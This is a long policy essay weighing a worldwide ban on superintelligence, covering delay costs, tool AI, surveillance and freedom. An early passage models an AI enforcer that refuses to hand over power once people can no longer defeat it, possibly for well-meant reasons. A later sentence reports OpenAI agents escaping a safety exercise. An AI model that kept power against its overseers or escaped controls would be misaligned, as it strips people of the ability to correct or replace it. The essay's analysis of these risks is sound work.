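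That condition may hold when the enforcer is new and fail later. Suppose that obeying the order to hand over is worth 8 to it, keeping power is worth 10, and a failed refusal is worth 0. If people have probability q of defeating a refusal, the AI refuses when

10 × (1 − q) > 8,

that is, when q is below 20%. In its first year, people might still be able to disconnect it. After two centuries in charge of the world's robots and cameras, it could probably ignore them. People who foresaw this would have a reason to shut it down early, and an AI that expected them to do so would have a reason to act even earlier, which is the hostile equilibrium.

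The designers could try to make the AI value the handover for its own sake, so that it always preferred obeying to keeping power. It might still refuse with good intentions. If nobody had learned to make a more intelligent AI safe by the end of Goertzel's 200 years, a Nanny that cared about people would have a strong argument for staying. People could not easily tell whether it was protecting them or just wanted to keep power, especially if only the Nanny was intelligent enough to judge whether its successor was safe.

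People could instead keep some way of forcing the handover, such as control of the enforcer's power supply. But if people could still overpower the enforcer after 200 years, a rival AI might be able to as well.

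## What would be lost by waiting?

A ban that held would prevent the harm a superintelligence could do, but it would also delay whatever cures and wealth such a system might bring. Depending on where the law drew the line, it could hold back AI much weaker than a superintelligence. Investors would lose part of what they had put into AI, and governments would have to pay inspectors. Adding investors' losses to the value of the products people went without would count some of the same money twice, because a share price is mostly a forecast of profits.

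### One year's delay, counted in lives

About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths. Each year of waiting then costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, so a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

The answer moves a lot with the assumptions:

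| Assumption changed | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 0.37 |
| ASI would prevent every death | 60 million | 0.73 |
| ASI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 0.07 |
| ASI has only a 50% chance of delivering this | 15 million | 0.18 |
| ASI has only a 10% chance of delivering this | 3 million | 0.04 |
| Other medicine would prevent a third of the same deaths | 20 million | 0.24 |
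| The catastrophe would kill half of humanity, not all | 30 million | 0.73 |

Whether research can achieve such a fall depends on how much risk there is to remove. If the risk starts at 10%, a year's work has to bring it down to 9.63%, which seems modest. If it starts at 1%, the same year has to remove more than a third of it, and if it starts below 0.37%, even removing all of it would not justify a year's delay. By the same calculation, removing a 10% risk completely would justify a ban of at most about 27 years.

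Even if slow clinical trials meant that a superintelligence would save few people in its first years, a year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year, so the lives would still be lost, only later. A stronger objection to the original figure is that most people who die are old. If each prevented death added ten years of life, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even would fall to 0.09 points. But if the AI could stop ageing, old and young alike would gain centuries, and the break-even would return to the original figure.

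Counting people not yet born changes the answer far more than anything in the table. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would also prevent a trillion lives, and the break-even would fall to 0.003 points.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended this reasoning to settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It has around 10^13 stars, and if each could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would waste no more than about 1% of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

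This argument only works for someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democracy could not use it, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by everyone now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Bostrom himself accepted in 2003 that people who care only about those who exist, or will exist anyway, have to weigh speed against safety.

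### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

He worked out that case 23 years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now, with a chance *x* of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

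(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. He compares this to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

The 97% applies only to a choice between now and never. If people can wait while research makes the system safer, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The death rate is m₀ (1/40 a year) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Some results:

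| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow research makes waiting mostly pointless, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary.

The formula has a weakness that matters for short delays. It gives people the same chance of dying every year, and an average of 40 remaining years then requires a death rate of 2.5%, or about 200 million deaths a year. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is 62 million. Putting the real rate of about 0.75% into the formula, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting nearly five years, where the table has "launch now". (For long delays 0.75% is too low, because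 today's population would age.)

Bostrom's later models add discounting, better quality of life and an aversion to risking one's life, and the best wait in them is usually still a few years at most. In one that bears directly on a ban, he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. The best plan is then often to build quickly and pause for months or a few years before release.

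The prohibition would stop the work before anyone has built a superintelligence. Whether it needs to stop that early depends largely on whether a finished system could be kept safely in a laboratory. In Bostrom's models, nothing goes wrong until launch, while Scher and colleagues insist on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. The escape of OpenAI agents from a safety exercise in July is evidence for stopping earlier.

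Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts the danger of building each stronger model as well as the danger of using it. In one scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then carries out the development it would have done anyway, which takes a smaller share of its computing power because it has many more chips by then. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. If safety research is as productive as the scenario's forecasters believe, the loss could be as little as 4.1%. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the plan allows a delay of only a year, so these are estimates of the losses from a slowdown rather than a ban.

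In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole exercise, complaining that it leaves out consent and future generations, whom many living people care about. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. Life expectancy is also an average. At a risk of 97%, almost everybody would expect to die, but a small chance of an enormously long life offsets those deaths in the average. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

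In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply apparently from Bostrom says he doesn't endorse this stance all things considered and sees it as one component of a fuller view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a government deciding on a ban needs the fuller view, which the paper doesn't supply.

### Is being richer worth the risk?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from income instead of lifespan. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. It is worth running as long as

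value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple is below the threshold of 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so people should start the AI. As they get richer, they value life more relative to further wealth, and they should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches ten.

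How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its appeal. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of income is worth the same, the left-hand side rises with the logarithm of consumption. It goes from six to ten when consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or 55. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If extra income loses value faster (a coefficient γ of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), people should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is five, which is below the initial six, so nobody should start.

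Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment of adoption. It gives the highest risk worth taking for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%:

| γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In this model, extra money is worth less the more a person has, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. For γ of 2 or more, longer lives account for most of the risk people should accept. Even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

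*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) sets a far lower limit on acceptable risk, using a model that leaves out longer lives. With growth of 30% a year and γ of 1.5, the highest acceptable extinction risk is only 0.28%. (The text gives 0.0028%, but the paper's results show 0.28%.) Under logarithmic utility the same model gives 45%, so a modest difference in assumptions about how people value money changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

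All these thresholds compare adopting the AI with never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to test pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that some are worthwhile. A threshold of 29% is therefore a much weaker reason against a five-year ban than against a permanent one.

### What people could go on using

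Most of the proposals would leave existing AI alone, and it is already useful. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The patients were simulated and the doctors were not specialists, so these results can't be used to estimate the number of lives saved. But they suggest that hospitals could gain a great deal from AI that a ban on superintelligence would still allow.

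Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of about GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without anything bigger. Companies would still be learning to use such models long after a ban began. They would lose the next generation of models, and how much that matters depends on the law. The MIRI agreement, with its limit of 10^24 operations, would stop most improvement in general models immediately. The permanent part of the Sanders and Casar bill would allow improvement until a model outperformed people in most domains. A low limit is safer, but it rules out more AI that might have been harmless, in addition to the machine learning research that a ban would restrict.

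Aguirre's answer is "tool AI". He considers autonomy, generality and high intelligence dangerous in combination. A chess program is highly intelligent but has little autonomy or generality, and a question-answering "oracle" can be general and intelligent without being autonomous. He would permit systems with one of these properties, permit those with two under careful controls, and prohibit those with high levels of all three. He would also combine components into larger systems that people could follow and stop. He argues that biologists with excellent tools could get almost everything humanity wants from AI, and that the world doesn't need a data centre full of artificial geniuses because it has millions of human researchers.

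AlphaFold is a good example for him. Training it took roughly 10^20 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute and a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI agreement would start to require approval.

The usual reply is that the largest gains need general systems. Predicting a protein's shape is one step in making a drug, and somebody still has to choose the target, run the trial and notice side effects. Growiec and Prettner extend this argument to the whole economy. They expect growth of about 1.75% a year while human thought remains the bottleneck, which doubles output in 40 years. With full automation, they think 20–30% is possible, which doubles output in two to four years. They also expect full automation to mean handing important decisions to AI, so the extra growth would come from the step that supporters of a ban fear most.

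Recent successes partly support the reply. MAI-DxO directs general-purpose language models, and Claude, which wrote the security proofs for 123 software libraries, is also a general model. These successes are evidence against keeping only narrow AI. But they came from models that already exist, none of which is a superintelligence, so we can't infer from them how much more people would gain from going far beyond today's general models. Aguirre also admits that the line is hard to maintain, since pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others.

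He concedes that curing every disease would take longer with tools alone and calls this "a real cost". He argues that people can wait until superintelligence is safe and "almost everyone" will still share the rewards. That is true of a wait of two or three years, but over 20 years, at today's rate, 1.2 billion people would die.

Good medical tools could also reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. A 50-year delay would then lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. He doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because trials and distribution are slow. Even so, medical AI is probably the most valuable thing for a ban to exempt, since it reduces the ban's main harm.

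### The money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

Some of that would survive a ban. Data centres could go on running permitted models, and cancelled orders would free steel and electricity for other uses. The losses would fall on shareholders, lenders and suppliers who had counted on the boom. Those losses could be severe, since the build-out has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Four of the companies plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, so if a ban is coming anyway, it would cost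 investors less if it came soon.

Inspectors would be cheap by comparison. The IAEA's regular budget is roughly half a billion dollars a year, and ten agencies of that size would cost less than 1% of those four companies' planned spending. Companies would also have to pay for monitoring equipment and accept delays, and these would probably cost more than the inspectors.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that at this value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, it makes sense to spend at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, even with no weight on future generations. This applies only to spending that works, so it would not justify paying for a ban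 that everyone evaded.

Even if the whole $3 trillion were lost, and a life were valued at a tenth of the American figure, the loss would be equivalent to 3 million lives, a tenth of the number lost to one year's delay in the break-even case. The investment at stake explains much of the opposition to a ban, but it is a small part of the case for or against one.

### If the ban never ended

Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. They want leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. A ban could also outlast its purpose. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. Each year's officials might prefer to leave the launch to their successors, especially if they were neither old nor ill. Competition would normally end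 the delay, because someone else would go ahead, so a worldwide ban is more likely to last too long if it is well enforced.

Under a permanent ban, people alive today would die at about the age they can expect to now. For those who count future generations, the ban may be far worse. Bostrom's 2003 paper defines an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and a ban that kept humanity from ever settling other stars would fit the second half.

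Suppose that a ban cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 2% but has a 5% chance of never ending. If losing superintelligence forever is as bad as extinction, the total risk falls only from 10% to about 7%. If it is half as bad, the 5% counts as 2.5% and the total falls to about 4.5%. The ban is worthwhile in both cases, but it would not be if the chance of it never ending were above about 8% in the first case or 16% in the second.

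A world without superintelligence would surely be less bad than extinction. It would still have people in it, with today's AI and whatever they invented later, and their descendants could repeal the ban, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. That difference favours waiting, provided the law gives somebody the power to end the ban and a regular occasion to consider it.

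## Who would hold the power, and what freedoms would be lost?

Whoever has the power to end a worldwide ban can also prolong it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes an authority that can stop every rival on Earth and also control taxes and territory. The prohibition doesn't require that much power, but the powers it does require could be used for other purposes. An inspector who can search any data centre for a banned training run can also read an opposition party's files, and an AI that can shut down any laboratory can also shut down a newspaper.

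### Ruled by something kind

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even becoming pets would be a disaster.

He relies on Philip Pettit's version of republicanism, a tradition that defines freedom as the absence of domination. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. Having this power is enough, even if it is never used, so a master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him.

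Applied to friendly AI, the argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence could override people's choices, and they could not stop it. (People who work on friendly AI accept this, which is why they want it to be friendly.)
2. A friendly one holds back only because it wants to.
3. People therefore keep their choices only for as long as it goes on wanting to.
4. That is domination, so they are unfree however well it treats them.

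Sparrow argues that citizens are free under a government only if they can check it when it fails to persuade them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so by this standard people would not be free under one, even if it asked them what they wanted and carried it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. A guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone would not satisfy him either, though he admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. He would accept only an AI that could not act against people's interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one. Permanently locking in its motives would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what those interests are.

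*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing a superintelligence with an independent central bank. Legislators can change the bank's mandate and occasionally do. But a legal right to override a superintelligence is of little use if people can't exercise it in practice, and reforming the institution doesn't help because the problem is the gap in ability between them and it.

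The last step is the most open to dispute. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that some philosophers prefer to define freedom as non-interference. On their view, unused power takes away little or no freedom, and a truly reliable guarantee would make the loss negligible. Sparrow concedes that some circumstances might justify becoming an AI's pets. A parent whose child is dying of something only the AI can cure might well agree. So his argument identifies a serious drawback of friendly superintelligence but doesn't establish that this drawback outweighs everything else.

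If he is right, though, the prohibition should not have an exception for AI that is proven friendly, because that AI would be just as powerful. His argument is also strong against an AI enforcer but much weaker against an elected government, which voters can remove.

### Does power corrupt machines?

Yudkowsky took the other side in November 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK*, he argued that a singleton needn't do anything nasty, and that one may be better than a world where many agents compete for resources and have no security except constant defence and deterrence. He added that any future that reliably prevents slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop people doing certain things with their own computers. His idea of a singleton was broad enough to include a worldwide system that answered to an 80% majority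 vote.

Republican theorists, who define freedom as the absence of domination, should take the point about slavery seriously. A mind locked inside a private computer would be as thoroughly dominated as anyone could be, and nobody could rescue it without some authority above its owner. Banning a superintelligence that could rule over everyone might therefore leave many private owners free to dominate the minds they hold.

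Hanson replied that planning to build an AI that takes over the world sounds like declaring total war on everybody else. Another participant preferred a world of rival powers, even if it meant many casualties, because a tyrant who captured a singleton (a single power that controls the world) might never lose control of it.

Yudkowsky again answered the worry that absolute power corrupts by saying that this is a human trait, and Goertzel later agreed. They are probably right about an AI designed from scratch with explicit goals, since nothing would make it want flattery or revenge. Their answer is less certain for today's models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may pick up human vices from it.

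An AI can also abuse power without being corrupt, because if its goals are slightly wrong, it will use all the power it has to pursue them. People would still have to set it up, and Yudkowsky conceded that trusting them is not a simple problem. Even his 80% vote would let 6.6 billion people impose whatever they wanted on the other 1.6 billion.

### Tracking chips and researchers

If governments enforce the ban, the fear is of ordinary repression. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, objected that preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* includes the exchange. One reply was that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and the writer Scott Alexander asked why Ball's version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing.

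Researchers at MIRI take this fear seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls authoritarian control a major risk of centralising computing power, and treats how to avoid it as an open question. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. A state that knows where every leading researcher works and can summon them for interviews could easily use those powers against any researcher who criticises it. China, whose courts answer to the ruling party, would help to run the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

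Advocates reply that the monitoring could be narrow. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, argues that banning one more technology adds very little to what states already control, and that the ban need not intrude on the average person any more than nuclear controls do. It notes that the ban would apply to governments too. But it concedes that in ten years people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop, unless governments restrict chips and research first.

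The danger of monitoring depends heavily on how many people are watched. Suppose investigators wrongly suspect 1% of the innocent people they monitor. If they monitor the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, about 700 innocent people come under suspicion. If they monitor ten million people with basic knowledge of the field, the figure is 100,000, and with two billion computer owners it is 20 million. Narrow monitoring is much less dangerous, but it stays narrow only if the research restrictions work, so protecting ordinary people's privacy means limiting researchers' freedom to publish.

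The other reply is that power would be more concentrated without a ban. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company would then probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if nobody could control it, every state would lose its sovereignty. Either outcome would be much worse than a register of chips.

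This is a good answer while the ban holds. But if the ban ends with a single global project, as Scher and colleagues suggest it might, whoever runs the project could have the same power as the ten individuals. They mention that leaders might want to solve this problem before lifting the restrictions. And if the ban fails, people could end up with both the inspectors' powers and a superintelligence.

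### The vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019) makes the most general case for this kind of policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing it.

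In one of Nick Bostrom's scenarios, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to use such a weapon whatever the punishment, so states would have to stop these people beforehand. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings for suspicious activity. If this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income.

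Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow a better one to be tried. He considers the system in advance because it would take years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning. States could build it and leave it switched off, though he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

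Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence with the dangers that come from a few powerful actors, and for those he thinks agreements between states matter more than watching citizens. Stronger domestic surveillance might even make conflict between states worse. The collars therefore shouldn't be used as an argument about superintelligence today. They would become relevant if anyone could build a superintelligence at home, so his paper is a reason to act before that happens.

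Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who gets to speak for "humanity" and fear that a global security elite would pass off its own interests as everyone's. They also warn that security measures tend to multiply when they address risks, which may be distant and uncertain, rather than threats, which are direct and looming. The British bill's rules on precursors could grow in this way, since many things might contribute to building a superintelligence.

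The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may create the people it is supposed to catch. Ye Wenjie, in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade. If surveillance catches 90% of 100 would-be destroyers, ten remain. If it also drives another 900 people to join them and still catches 90%, a hundred remain. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and a novel is thin evidence for it. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and find out which are dangerous. A ban on superintelligence fits that advice fairly well, because it prohibits one dangerous technology and leaves the others alone.

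*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* tentatively rejects worldwide real-time surveillance for now because it could make a totalitarian regime permanent. A reader's reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique of Bostrom's hypothesis, points out that Bostrom discusses these dangers himself.

### Enhanced humans and copied brains

Taken literally, a rule against creating any entity smarter than the enforcer would bar AI, genetically enhanced people and whole brain emulations, which are working copies of particular human brains run as software. It would also cover animals genetically modified to be superintelligent, a possibility Sparrow raises as a joke.

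*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists human enhancement and emulation as possible ways to make humanity wiser without today's kind of AI. A literal ban would rule out both, even though they might help people meet the conditions for lifting it.

The literal rule is hard to defend when applied to enhanced humans. Parents often have children cleverer than themselves, and no law requires them to prove beforehand that the child will be friendly. An enhanced child takes about 20 years to grow up, can't be copied, and lives under the same laws as everyone else. Enforcing the rule would also mean policing pregnancy. Enhancement could still produce a ruling class, but governments could deal with that through rules on fairness and access.

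Whether to ban emulations of human brains is harder to decide. An emulation would start with a human being's values, which no one can guarantee of an AI. But its owner could run it at a hundred times normal speed or make ten thousand copies, and humans with that much power have a poor record. A sensible rule would therefore restrict speed, copying and self-modification for any kind of mind. It shouldn't require proof of friendliness, because no human could provide that either.

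A ban would deny some people something they badly want. Goertzel hopes to make several copies of himself, keep some roughly as he is now, and let others fuse with immensely powerful AI minds. He wants the same for anyone else who wishes it. These people already exist, so their complaint is easy to understand, and supporters of a ban would have to justify it to them.

It is much less clear whether a ban can wrong a being that nobody has created. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, holds that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings, and *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) reports that some advocates of AI rights regard imposing human values on our "mind children" as forced assimilation. But if the ban works, the mind children never exist, so there is nobody to wrong. People can still think the universe is worse without them, just as some count the loss of future generations. That is a reason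 to regret the ban, even though no particular being has a claim against it.

The assimilation complaint fails for a related reason. An AI built to be friendly would not otherwise have had truer values of its own. If its builders had not given it those values, they would have made a different AI or none. Once a being exists, however, people can wrong it. If officials destroyed an illegal superintelligence, as the Sanders and Casar bill provides, and it could suffer or wanted to live, they would be harming it. They might still be right to destroy it, but that harm is another reason to prevent its creation.

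### Whose consent?

Hibbard ended his 2003 plan for regulation with "the consent of the governed". He argued that some rich and powerful institution would create the first superintelligence, which would reflect that institution's values. The only safe creator, in his view, was a democratic government under pressure from an aggressive public movement. He also thought people resist changes that others force on them. His plan needed police powers only until a safe AI took over, but that limit is less reassuring if voters could not dismiss the AI.

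Getting the whole world's consent is harder than getting one country's. The United States and China contain roughly a fifth of humanity, yet under the MIRI agreement they could at first decide what everyone else may build and enforce that decision with sanctions or bombing. A company building a superintelligence would be worse in this respect, because it could endanger everyone without consulting them. A ban needs less consent than launching a superintelligence, because people can reverse a ban.

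Goertzel's bar on acts that a strong majority would oppose protects people less than it seems to. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the Nanny may do something that 60% of people oppose. It may also persecute an unpopular minority if most people don't mind. Nobody gets to vote, either. Bostrom sets a higher bar for preventive policing, since his argument supports suppressing only what a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. The 64% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll are a clear majority, but probably not a very large supermajority.

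### What safeguards would prevent

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A ban or police power that continues because nobody ends it | Renewal out of habit, or a race on the day of expiry |
| Shared control | One party using the system against its enemies | Abuse that all the parties agree on |
| Appeal to a court | A wrong decision against a particular person or company | Harm done before the hearing |
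| Narrow legal scope | Inspectors using what they find for other purposes | Legislators widening the scope later |

An expiry date suits the police powers better than the ban itself. If the ban ended on a known day, every country would have a reason to stockpile chips for the day after. Surveillance powers benefit from an expiry date because a government that has the equipment will be reluctant to give it up. A law could keep the ban in force until legislators repealed it, but make the power to track researchers lapse every three years unless they renewed it.

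Bostrom suggests sharing control through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve before the system reveals anything, and each official sees only what the task requires. Suppose three parties must agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling into bad hands. The chance that all three do is 0.1%. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a justified request, the system will fail to act about 14% of the time. The protection is weaker if the same political movement can take over all three. Under the MIRI agreement, the American and Chinese vetoes protect each government from the other, but not a Chinese researcher from the Chinese government or a small country from both.

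A right of appeal comes closest to what Pettit means by freedom, since it lets people contest a decision and possibly win. Hibbard wanted a court with judges, lawyers for both sides and expert witnesses. A researcher could use such a court to challenge an order to stop work, if the government had to show its evidence, but a country whose data centre had already been bombed would gain little from it.

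These safeguards would do little to restrain an AI enforcer, because it could ignore a court or an expiry date if it were strong enough. Goertzel's AI Nanny would hear people's appeals against its own decisions.
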